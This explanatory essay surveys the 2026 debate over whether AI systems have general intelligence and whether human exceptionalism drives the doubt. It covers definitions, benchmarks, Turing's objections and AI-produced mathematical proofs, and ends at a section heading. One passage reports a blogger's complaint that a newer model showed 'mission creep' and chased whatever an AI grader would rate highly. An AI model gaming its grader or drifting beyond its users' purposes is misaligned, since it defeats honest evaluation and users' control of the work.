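# Human exceptionalism and the resistance to accepting evidence of machine general intelligence

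## What general intelligence means and what is claimed for machines in 2026

Human exceptionalism is the view, older than computers, that humans differ in kind, and not only in degree, from everything else in nature and from anything they can build. It now figures in a dispute over whether machines have general intelligence, meaning competence across many kinds of cognitive task, including unfamiliar ones. A machine with this competence is called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Some philosophers and AI researchers think that such machines already exist, and that many people refuse to see this because they want humans to stay unique. Others think that the evidence is weak, or that the human intellect really does differ in kind.

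### The claims of September 2026

The dispute intensified on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released a model named GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reported that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He did not say which definition. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes an account of the same briefing in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had reached AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was a "mission concept or spiritual concept". OpenAI's launch page does not declare that Astra is AGI, as Goldstuck points out in *AI is now superior to humans*.

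Brockman was no more exact about the date. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said that the model that crosses most people's threshold might be Astra, the one before it or the one after it. Earlier in the year, he had said he was "70 to 80% there", according to the trade magazine R&D World.

Within days Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, went further and said that AGI had arrived, as Revell (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. It was his second such declaration of the year, as TechSpot noted in *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. The first time, his working definition was modest, an AI agent that creates a billion-dollar app which goes viral for a while and then dies away. R&D World reports that in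 the same conversation he gave 100,000 such agents no chance of building another Nvidia. Both men have products to sell, which is a reason to want more evidence than their word, though not a reason to think them wrong.

More seriously, nobody can check what they said. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the organisation behind the field's conference and journal, found that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. Without one of these, no observation could show that either man is wrong, and critics have to guess what claim they are disputing.

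### Intelligence, generality and consciousness

Many guesses about AGI go wrong because people use the abbreviation for several ideas. Here, general intelligence means competence across a range of tasks rather than skill at one. People disagree about how broad and how deep that competence must be. An AGI is a machine with general intelligence. Neither term implies that the machine surpasses people or feels anything.

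Superintelligence is intelligence far above that of the best humans, a much higher bar than general intelligence. The difference is easiest to see if we treat breadth and level of performance as separate scales. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and useless for everything else. The first large language models, which are programs trained to predict the next word of a text, could barely construct an argument, but people could ask them about almost anything. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* uses these examples to explain the view of Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, that machines became general when they acquired language and have been improving since.

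In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published Levels of AGI, a framework that rates systems on two scales, performance and generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel summarise it in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). Above an "emerging" stage, a "competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "expert" system at the 90th and a "virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, ranks as virtuoso but narrow, and the systems of about 2024 ranked as general but only emerging. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the framework with grading autonomy, or how far a system works without supervision, separately from both scales, so that people can disagree about a system's independence without disagreeing about its intelligence.

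The framework is weak on generality, the point that matters most here, because it sorts systems into "narrow" and "general" with nothing in between. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to this and propose five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are. If they are right, "Is it AGI?" is like "Is he tall?", because people can agree on every measurement and still answer differently without deceiving themselves.

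Consciousness is distinct from general intelligence. It means having experiences, so that there is something it feels like to be the creature. Most people suppose that a mouse can feel pain, though it could not fill in a tax return, and a machine might conceivably fill in the return without feeling anything. DeepMind's more recent paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), leaves experience out. It divides general intelligence into ten faculties, including perception, learning, reasoning and social cognition, and judges each by what a system accomplishes, whatever the mechanism inside it. One of the ten is metacognition, but the paper defines this as the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking, which a tester can also look for in behaviour.

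People blur these distinctions in ordinary talk. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who say "AGI" nowadays mean superintelligence, or are asking whether the machine is conscious or has a soul. This confusion produces false disagreements. Someone who takes AGI to mean a mind greater than any human's will find the September claims absurd, and someone who takes it to mean an inner life may find them creepy. But a person who says that Astra is broadly competent has claimed neither.

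A chief executive's scheme, published on the business site Mondaq, shows how much the verdict on machine general intelligence depends on what the term means. He ranks four thresholds from lowest to highest and grades current systems on each. He says they have passed the threshold for reasoning and synthesising knowledge but have a long way to go in acting in the world. He sees only mimicry of inner experience, and nothing of moral and social life. The scheme carries little authority because it rests on his own research, which was still in peer review. Separating the four questions is sensible, but ranking them is less so, because it implies that experience is a more advanced grade of intelligence than reasoning, whereas a mouse seems to have experience without advanced reasoning.

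### How the word changed hands

According to Burnell and colleagues, Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper, for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and that could serve almost anywhere a human intelligence would otherwise be needed. Shane Legg, a co-author of that account, came up with the same phrase independently in 2001, and Ben Goertzel used it as the title of a book that he and Cassio Pennachin published in 2007. Goertzel and Pennachin defined it differently. They did not require human-level performance, but they did require a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, the ability to solve varied problems in varied settings, and the ability to learn to solve problems that the system did not know about when it was created.

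The few people who joined this effort were not much respected. The field was in one of its periodic slumps in the 1990s, and Goertzel told Musser that anyone who talked about building real thinking machines was considered "a nutcase". The group saw nothing special about the human level and so expected machines to pass it eventually, but they treated this as a later stage.

Companies then adopted the term and began to define it by the work a system can do. OpenAI's Charter, a statement of the company's principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that this sets two conditions, breadth across kinds of work and the ability to do it without step-by-step direction. The word "outperform" arguably adds a third, since a system could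 meet Goertzel and Pennachin's definition while being worse than people at nearly everything. For some years the term also had legal force, because OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft attached consequences to reaching AGI.

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes a table of other definitions. In one from 2022, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of language models, asked for a general and flexible intelligence at least as resourceful and reliable as human intelligence. Neither the 2007 book nor the Charter explicitly requires reliability, and current systems draw the most complaints for lacking it. Another definition in the table requires a machine to perform every human cognitive skill better than the smartest humans, which is usually called superintelligence.

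By 2026, the people who had made the term "AGI" famous had lost enthusiasm for it. According to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, dismissed AGI days before the Astra launch as "a very poorly defined term" and, at best, an irrelevant marketing term. Siegler cynically concludes that if AGI is only a marketing term, OpenAI loses nothing by using it in its marketing.

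The bar for general intelligence has moved in both directions. Musser writes that machines reached AGI several years ago by some older definitions but still lack essential faculties by others. Two pioneers of the field, Ben Goertzel and Joscha Bach, are among the doubters. Goertzel, who has been using Astra, says it only does faster what he could do himself and lacks a creative spark. Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to train on the whole internet first, and would learn better than a person after reading less. His objection is about how a system acquired its abilities, while DeepMind's framework considers only the abilities themselves, so evidence that meets one standard may have no bearing on the other.

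### What the machines have done

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes a task, against 65.7% and 75 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar, game-like puzzles without instructions, it scored 62.7% in the organisers' standard set-up and 99.9% in one that let it keep its reasoning from move to move. The organisers say that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. Results for office work were weaker. Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks in real software, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can carry a workflow through many steps, though Sol had scored only 18.1% on the latter. The most spectacular and most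 contested result came days after the launch, when OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Two mathematicians who had just proved a closely related result questioned how the company had arrived at its own. OpenAI denied the allegation, and the proof had not yet been peer reviewed.

The figures do little to settle whether machines meet the Charter's standard of outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. Failing more than half of AutomationBench's workflows suggests they don't, but nobody designed the benchmark as a fair sample of the economy. The puzzles matter more than the mathematics under the 2007 definition because they test learning on the spot.

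The AGI Society compared Astra more systematically with the tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. These include Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, and the Lovelace Test, in which it has to produce something that its designers cannot explain. For both, the Society cited evidence only from earlier GPT models. The tests also include Nilsson's employment test, which asks whether a machine can do the jobs that people do for pay, the "coffee test" of making a cup of coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and a recent set of ten tasks from Marcus and Miles Brundage. The Society found that Astra's results are relevant to several proposed components of general intelligence, that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on others, and that the field has no generally accepted empirical test. It also cautioned against pooling results from different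 models. The Navier–Stokes argument came from a different and more capable model, so it is evidence of what OpenAI can build rather than of what Astra can do.

Better tests may help, but they are not ready. Burnell and colleagues want to give the same tasks to a machine and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then report what share of the people the machine beats on each of the ten faculties. A system that fell below the median on even one faculty would count as having a significant weakness, however well it did on the others. In March 2026 they could not yet produce a full set of these results for a real system. Good benchmarks existed for problem solving and world knowledge, but those for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition had large gaps. The public evidence is therefore most plentiful for abilities in which machines are already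 known to be strong, and anyone who concludes from it that machines have or lack general intelligence is extrapolating.

### Human exceptionalism and the four positions

Exceptionalism can be a claim of fact, that humans have some capacity nothing else has, or a claim of value, that humans matter most. People often make both claims, but neither entails the other. A being could have a unique talent and deserve no special consideration for it, and parents love their children whether or not they are unusually good at anything.

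Brockman himself separates the two. In the Stratechery interview where he spoke of being in the AGI era, he also said that people are valuable because they are human and have feelings, not just because they can do tasks. Even if the first statement is true, it doesn't undercut the second. The factual claim that humans have a unique capacity is more vulnerable, but only in some versions. If that capacity is general intelligence, a generally intelligent machine refutes the claim. If it is moral judgement or the making of meaning, as the writer on Mondaq believes, a person can accept that the machine reasons and still hold the claim. Whether a machine is generally intelligent, whether it is conscious and what is special about humans are separate questions, and answering one doesn't settle the others.

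People who have thought about the matter fall roughly into four camps:

- The evidence for general intelligence in machines is already sufficient, and human self-regard explains much of the refusal to accept it.
- The evidence falls short, and it would fall short whatever one thought about humans.
- Human intellect really is different in kind, so that a machine's success on tests does not show that it has the same thing.
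- Humans can be special without being the only general intelligence, because what is special about them lies elsewhere.

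## The view that the evidence is sufficient and human self-regard explains much of the refusal

The suspicion that people deny machines intelligence out of pride is about as old as the computer. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who worked out the theory behind general-purpose computers, raised it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to deserve discussion, so he replaced it with one that an experiment could answer, which was whether a computer could do well in his imitation game. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a computer and a person and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that within about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. He then answered the objections he expected, two of which concern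 human superiority.

### Turing on souls and on heads in the sand

The theological objection holds that thinking is a function of the immortal soul, and that God has given a soul to every man and woman but to no animal or machine, so no animal or machine can think. Turing accepted none of this, but he replied in theological terms. He said the argument restricts God's omnipotence, because God could give an elephant a soul if he saw fit, presumably along with a brain good enough to use it. He thought the same was true of a machine, even if people find that harder to accept. In his view, engineers who built a thinking machine would no more usurp God's power than parents do when they have children. Turing also pointed out that people in Galileo's time had quoted scripture to refute Copernicus.

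Turing's reply to the theological objection removes one reason to think that machines can't think in principle. If a machine could have a soul, then whether a particular machine thinks depends on what that machine is like, and we have to examine it to find out. The reply doesn't show that any machine thinks, and a believer can still say that God could give a machine a soul but hasn't. Most readers have taken the reply as decisive, but *God, souls, and Turing* disputes this and defends the objection.

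The objection Turing called "heads in the sand" is that thinking machines would have dreadful consequences, so we should hope and believe that they can't exist. He wrote that few people put it so openly, but that it affects most of those who think about the matter. In his view, people like to believe that humans are superior to the rest of creation, and would most like that superiority to be necessary, because then humans could not lose it. He thought the theological argument owed its popularity to the same feeling. He expected the feeling to be strong in "intellectual people", who value the power of thinking more than others do and are more inclined to base human superiority on it. If he was right, the scholars best equipped to judge a thinking machine also have the most to lose if one exists. He thought the argument too insubstantial to need refuting, and said consolation would be more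 appropriate.

Later in the paper, Turing discusses critics who argued from mathematical logic that every machine has limits which the human mind escapes. He thought that most of them would accept the imitation game as a basis for discussion, but that people who objected because they believed in the soul or dreaded thinking machines "would probably not be interested in any criteria". This suggests that people who think the evidence is sufficient today could recognise such motives by asking a doubter what a machine would have to do to change his mind, and seeing whether he has an answer.

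Turing also attributed some doubt to causes other than pride. Many people told him that a machine could never be kind, have a sense of humour, learn from experience or do something really new. He traced most of these claims to ordinary induction. People had seen thousands of machines, all ugly and each built for one narrow purpose, and had concluded that machines must be like that. Even someone with no stake in human dignity could make this mistake of generalising from a limited sample.

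Turing offered only his own impression as evidence of anyone's motives, and he may not have thought he needed more. Jack Copeland's introduction to Turing's paper quotes Turing's friend Robin Gandy, who said Turing meant the paper less as a penetrating contribution to philosophy than as "propaganda" to make scholars take intelligent behaviour in computers seriously.

### An early claim that the machines had arrived

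Turing was writing about machines that did not yet exist. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that ChatGPT and its rivals had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. They compared these models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable by later standards but that we now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer, because people could program it for many kinds of tasks.

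Their case rests on breadth. Older AI programs did one thing: MYCIN diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended treatment, SYSTRAN translated, and Deep Blue played chess. According to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, the new models were general in five respects: they could handle almost any topic, many kinds of task, several kinds of input such as text and images, and dozens of languages, and they could take instruction. The last matters most because a user can show a model a few examples of a new task, or simply describe it, and the model will attempt it without retraining. One of their examples is the "equiantonym", a word they made up for a pair of opposites with the same number of letters. A model can look for equiantonyms although nobody trained it to, whereas a narrow system's engineers have to foresee every task it will perform.

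The claim is narrower than its title suggests. It covers only tasks that people can do, can pose and answer in ordinary language, and can score, which leaves out manual work and much else. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig admitted that the models invented citations and court cases and made simple arithmetic mistakes, but argued that anyone who demands a system without flaws, including the flaws people have, is asking for superintelligence.

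They also said that there is a real break between narrow and general intelligence, which seems to conflict with their claim that general intelligence is continuous and should be measured with a scorecard rather than a yes or no. The most charitable reading is that the break lies between systems confined to preset tasks and systems that can attempt any task someone describes, and that general systems differ from one another only in degree. On that reading, they had good grounds to call the models of 2023 general.

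Agüera y Arcas and Norvig gave four reasons why most commentators refused to acknowledge machine general intelligence. Only one is devotion to human or biological exceptionalism. The others are scepticism about the tests, commitment to rival theories of intelligence, and worry about what AGI would do to the economy.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig called scepticism about tests healthy and shared some of it. When a person passes a law exam, we assume he can do many related things, but engineers may have tuned a model to exactly that type of question. Fluent prose also misleads people. They named this the "Chauncey Gardiner effect", after the hero of *Being There*, whom people take seriously only because he looks like someone they should take seriously.

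They had less patience with rival theories, such as Gary Marcus's view that robust AI needs explicit symbols and rules. A critic who predicts that neural networks will fail has made an empirical claim, which a network can refute by passing a well-made test. But they reject any requirement that a system work in a certain way to count as intelligent, whatever it can do. They think the test should be enough, and that if it isn't, it should be improved.

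The claim about exceptionalism covers only doubters whom no measurement moves, and it is cautious: their reluctance "can be driven" by a wish to keep something special about the human spirit. People often repeat it as the much stronger claim that self-regard explains most of the disagreement.

Three years on, the claim has held up fairly well but has not prevailed. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig predicted that people would recognise these models as the first AGI "decades from now", so it is too early to judge that prediction. Their advice not to read too much into current failures has aged well. The models of 2023 made mistakes in simple arithmetic, whereas Astra, by OpenAI's figures, solves nearly all of a set of research-level problems. They were too optimistic about sustained work. They thought that models able to plan and run an online business reliably, from market research to advertising,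 were probably imminent, but in tests Astra still fails at most multi-step office workflows.

Opinion is still divided. In *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, an early 2026 discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini wrote that the answer had been yes "for more than two years", or almost since the essay appeared. Several other readers thought the answer was obviously no.

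### The argument from how we judge other people

The most careful case for this position is the article they were arguing about, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a 2026 Comment in *Nature*. In it, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the machine learning theorist Mikhail Belkin, and the linguist and computer scientist Leon Bergen answered yes.

The article uses a common informal definition, under which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. Johnson explains in the University of California's account of the article that such a system need not be perfect or master every field, since no individual does. It also does not have to work like a human brain or surpass people. It is measured against one person, not the pooled knowledge of the species. Chen concludes that insofar as individual humans have general intelligence,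 current language models have it too.

Chen and colleagues assume that humans have general intelligence and set aside the view that nobody does. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, singles this out as the important step. Turing had an exact notion of a universal computer, which can imitate any other, but Easwaran doubts that Turing would have applied that notion to intelligence. The objection matters for anyone who claims outright that machines have general intelligence, but less in a dispute with human exceptionalists, who are unlikely to reply that humans lack it too.

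Chen and colleagues don't set an exact threshold, because any threshold would be arbitrary. We can recognise clear cases without one. A human has general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't.

We infer other people's understanding from what they do, say and solve, without looking inside their heads. No single test is conclusive, but the evidence accumulates. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best account for everything we have observed. A student who answers one hard question may have been lucky or have seen it before. If he goes on to answer unfamiliar questions in six subjects, explains his reasoning and deals with follow-ups, understanding becomes a better explanation than luck or memory. Chen and colleagues argue that we should judge machines the same way. A leaked exam paper might explain one high score by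 a model, but it explains good results across mathematics, languages, programming and conversation less well.

They sort the evidence into three tiers:

| Tier | What it asks for | Their verdict on the best language models |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Met |
| Expert | Gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Met |
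| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific discoveries | Not claimed, and not required |

The evidence for the lowest tier includes a March 2025 study, also from UC San Diego, in which judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans. GPT-4.5 did better than Turing predicted, but this is weak evidence of general intelligence. Jones, who had run an earlier Turing test at the same university, said in Communications of the ACM that it is hard to say whether the test can identify anything so general. Players in his experiment expected the models to do well, which made them more likely to mistake a person for a machine.

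The argument depends mainly on the expert tier. Few people reach that level in even one field, yet we credit the rest with general intelligence. The case has grown stronger since February 2026. Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles are better evidence than olympiad medals that a model can handle unfamiliar problems. If OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof survives review, it will be a candidate for the superhuman tier, though it came from a different model.

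The ladder is less reliable for machines than for people, however. In people, success at hard tasks is a good sign of success at easier ones, so a tester who meets an olympiad medallist doesn't bother to check whether she can tell an ear from a foot. One reader at Leiter Reports described models that drew a good possum and then labelled its body parts more or less at random. Another replied that this was probably an engineering problem that companies would soon fix. Either way, a machine's success on a high rung does not guarantee success on the lower ones.

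*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) is about this unevenness. It treats general intelligence as the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, and denies that general intelligence is a single capacity. If that is right, odd failures don't disqualify a machine, which supports Chen and colleagues' case, but "human-level" in their title doesn't refer to a definite level. *Turing cycles* (2026), a reply on a philosophy blog, objects to the title on similar grounds. It argues that human-level intelligence is a mixture of abilities, so the answer to whether machines have it is yes in one sense and no in another. Defenders of the position could drop "human-level" and keep "general" without weakening it much.

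The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to the comparison with other people. He writes at Daily Nous that a large enough table of stored replies could in principle correctly answer every typed question, and that nobody would call the table intelligent. An inference to the best explanation therefore has to take account of how a system came to produce its answers. We know something relevant about an unaided human speaker that we don't know about a machine. This doesn't affect the three tiers, but it means that the same performance from a human and a machine need not support the same conclusion.

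In the same discussion, Daniel Story finds the definition slippery, because Chen and colleagues define AGI by the tasks humans can do but call it anthropocentric bias to insist on tasks that involve moving about in the world. They answer the objection about physical tasks, and others about agency, learning and error, mostly by pointing to humans or imagined beings with the same supposed defect. The replies are necessarily short in a five-page article. Martin Peterson, who found the article convincing, reminded other readers that it was a comment, not a peer-reviewed paper.

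### Why the diagnosis needs its own evidence

The other half of the position is that human self-regard explains much of the refusal to accept the evidence. Belkin told Johnson that the topic is emotionally charged because it challenges human exceptionalism and our standing as uniquely intelligent, and the article closes by placing Turing in the line of Copernicus and Darwin. But machines could have general intelligence even if hardly anyone doubted it out of self-regard.

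People have many reasons besides self-regard to doubt that machines have general intelligence, and Johnson gives three. People confuse AGI with a perfect mind, companies set the bar by what would be profitable, and some people fear social upheaval. Johnson applies Turing's phrase "heads in the sand" to the last group, but a translator who fears for her job need not think that humans are unique. Financial interests can also influence the judgment. When OpenAI and Microsoft updated their agreement in October 2025, they added a panel of experts to verify any announcement of AGI, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. Lawyers could dispute such an announcement without any concern for human dignity.

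Many doubters also give arguments whose merits don't depend on what one thinks of humans. Brian Leiter, who runs Leiter Reports, the blog where Kirk-Giannini commented, argues that language models reason like law students because they learn law from written opinions, which sometimes omit the political or policy grounds for a judge's decision. Another reader of the blog asked what exactly we are calling intelligent, since the line between one chatbot and the next is largely a matter of branding. A third reader, who thought the case for machine intelligence was settled, wondered why most people "badly want the answer to be negative". He gave no examples to show that people want this, though he gave several of what the models can do.

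By Turing's sign, Maudlin seems to have his head in the sand, because he says that no output, however good, would be enough by itself. But he also says he would credit a silicon-based alien far more readily than a computer, because the alien would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did. Someone guarding human uniqueness would be unlikely to concede that much to an alien. Refusing a test of behaviour is therefore poor evidence of exceptionalism until we know what else the doubter would accept, and from whom.

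Self-regard can also lead people to deny intelligence to machines that do lack it. Turing thought that most people who considered the matter in 1950 felt the pull of human superiority, but he did not claim that the computers of his day could play the imitation game well. Someone who denied purely out of vanity that those computers could think was probably right. Showing that vanity explains the refusals of 2026 would require studying the people who refuse, which neither Turing nor Agüera y Arcas and Norvig did.

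## The view that the evidence falls short, whatever one thinks of humans

Some people who doubt that machines have general intelligence have spent their careers trying to build machines that do. Joscha Bach and Ben Goertzel began this work when it was still disreputable, and Goertzel sees nothing special about the human level of intelligence. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, left Meta to found a company working on a different kind of AI. Gary Marcus built an AI company and sold it to Uber. Their work makes it hard to believe that they reject the evidence because they can't bear the thought of a machine as clever as a person.

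They may have other biases. LeCun is promoting a rival design, and Marcus has argued for more than twenty years that neural networks are not enough by themselves, so both would be embarrassed if language models turned out to be generally intelligent. But Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were right to list commitment to a rival theory separately from devotion to human uniqueness, because a person can have the first without the second.

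Chen and colleagues call it anthropocentric to say that general intelligence needs a body. The philosopher Will Conner, commenting at Daily Nous, thinks this charge of bias is unfair. He says that no serious expert he knows of demands a human body, and that many would happily call some molluscs intelligent. In his account, they ask for a body because they think a general intelligence has to take in feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it. He takes no view on whether language models are generally intelligent. If doubters like these are not exceptionalists, their objections should be judged on the abilities they say are missing.

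### Learning after training

Engineers train a language model on an enormous body of text and then release it. What it learns from a user afterwards doesn't normally change the model itself. Goertzel's "robot college student test", described in Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works*, tests whether a machine can keep learning. Early chatbots failed it because nobody could put them through college, or even nursery school. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists continual learning among six unsolved problems, along with data efficiency, generalisation and reliability, and claims that language models have made no progress on any of them.

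David Duffy, another reader at Daily Nous, compares the models to people with neurological deficits. Patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, may not recall earlier conversations, and Duffy doesn't think this means they lack general intelligence. He is right that a being can be generally intelligent today even if it won't remember today's events tomorrow. But we wouldn't expect such a patient to learn a new profession, as we normally would of a general intelligence.

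A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten suspects that companies could do continual learning but have held back because of cost and practicality. Another replies that engineers can't turn a system that began by imitating text into a continual learner and would have to train one differently from the start. Both are guesses, and only a working system could show which is right.

The results of 2026 have narrowed the objection. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, Astra beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 puzzle levels and took an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than people. A machine that does this can learn something new on the spot, at least in closed puzzles where the same move always has the same effect. The large difference between Astra's two scores on these puzzles also suggests that software around a model can make up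 for some of what the model forgets. Nobody has shown a model improving at a job over a year as a new employee does, so the doubt about lasting learning remains.

### Learning from few examples

Children learn to talk after hearing far fewer words than a language model reads. Elisa Freschi, also at Daily Nous, thinks the easiest explanation is that a baby recognises patterns while a model relies on sheer quantity of data. Chen and colleagues had already answered this point, arguing by analogy that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a single year.

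The analogy is right about chess but less helpful about general intelligence. If we wanted one of the two masters to play an unfamiliar game well by next month, we would choose the one who learned chess in a year, because speed of learning is evidence of how someone will cope with new things. A slow learner can become a master, but his mastery is weaker evidence of what else he could do.

LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has taken in more data than a typical large language model is trained on. Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh* reports his figures. The model trains on about 20 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, at roughly three bytes each, which makes 60 terabytes. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, if the eyes send the brain about two megabytes a second, has taken in around 100 terabytes. LeCun concludes that children learn from watching and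 acting in the world, which text can't replace. The estimate is crude, since much of what a small child sees is the same few rooms, but it casts doubt on the claim that children learn from few examples, except where the examples are words.

ARC-AGI-3 is also relevant to this objection. If slow training matters because it predicts slow learning later, Astra is a counterexample, since it needed an enormous amount of training and then learned the puzzles in fewer moves than people. Freschi's objection is therefore weaker than when she made it in February.

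Bach's demand for a machine that learns better than a person while reading less is harder to test. Musser reports that Bach also objects to how much computing power current systems use for even the simplest query. The demand for better learning from less reading doesn't favor humans, because by definition no human could meet it. A machine that met it would be much better than today's, but general intelligence in the ordinary sense can't require that much without excluding us.

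### Forming goals

Conner's main criticism concerns agency. He finds it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to carry knowledge from one domain to another, form new goals in new situations, and pursue them flexibly. Chen and colleagues concede that language models don't form independent goals, and that even coding agents typically wait for a user to start them. They reply that an Oracle of Delphi that gave accurate answers, but only when asked, would still be intelligent. In their view, autonomy matters for moral responsibility but is not part of intelligence.

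Conner says he would press a student who wrote this for much more argument. He points out that the claim was only that general intelligence requires autonomy, not that intelligence consists in it, just as a fire requires oxygen but doesn't consist in it.

The oracle shows that something can be intelligent without having projects. It is less clear that the oracle would be generally intelligent, because much human thinking goes into deciding what to think about. A scientist chooses a problem, and a shopkeeper notices unprompted that a supplier is about to fail. But someone could ask the oracle every morning which problem to work on next, so the missing ability might amount to little more than a standing instruction.

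Companies began to sell something like that standing instruction in the autumn of 2026. *AI #188*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that OpenAI introduced Dots, an "always-on" agent based on Astra. Anthropic followed with Claude Duet, which thezvi's *AI #191* groups with other "proactive" agents. The claim that the machines act only when someone prompts them is now out of date. It is also harder to argue, as Conner's premise would imply, that language models can never qualify, since engineers can build an agent around one.

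But a user still sets up such an agent to serve the user's purposes. Even when agents depart from those purposes, they may not have formed goals in Conner's sense. In November, thezvi complained in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that a newer version of Astra was prone to "mission creep" and very good at going after whatever an AI grader would rate highly. This could reflect an unintended aim or only a habit left over from training. Such agents weaken the part of the objection about waiting for a prompt, but not the part about setting new goals in new situations.

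### Originality

Goertzel complained in September 2026 that Astra lacked a creative spark. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He produced the proof with Claude, the company's model. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof as correct a day later. Goertzel could not plausibly claim that he would have found this proof on his own, given more time.

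It is debatable how much of the originality was Claude's. According to Alpöge, as summarised in IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics. In a press report that appears in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, the mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". Someone who shares Goertzel's doubt can argue that the originality was Alpöge's.

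That is harder to say about the more than 370 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October. Most came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta report that Torres (2026) summarises in *No. 035*. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that are hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, sent her first impressions to her husband, Scott Aaronson, who published them in *Shtetl-Optimized* (Aaronson, 2026). She wrote that the proof introduces "a completely new bizarre code" and called it "some alien craziness". She also found the paper too badly written for anyone to read without help from an AI. Her reaction is better evidence of originality than a benchmark score, because she knew which ideas people had already tried.

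More results followed on 23 November, when Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of Valiant's conjecture, which researchers have treated since the 1970s as a warm-up for the question of whether P equals NP. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the bounds that the two proofs establish. The bounds differ, which suggests that the companies' models found different arguments.

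Mathematicians still find something missing from this work. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that mathematics is about asking "why?" and that the Riemann proof "doesn't answer it at all". The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* includes his remark among other reservations. thezvi's *AI #196* reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, but a shorter proof isn't necessarily an explanation. The same newsletter describes AIs as "remarkably bad" at writing. The claim that machines produce nothing new is no longer tenable in mathematics, but it may still be true of other creative work, and people still chose most of the questions.

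### Reliability and strange mistakes

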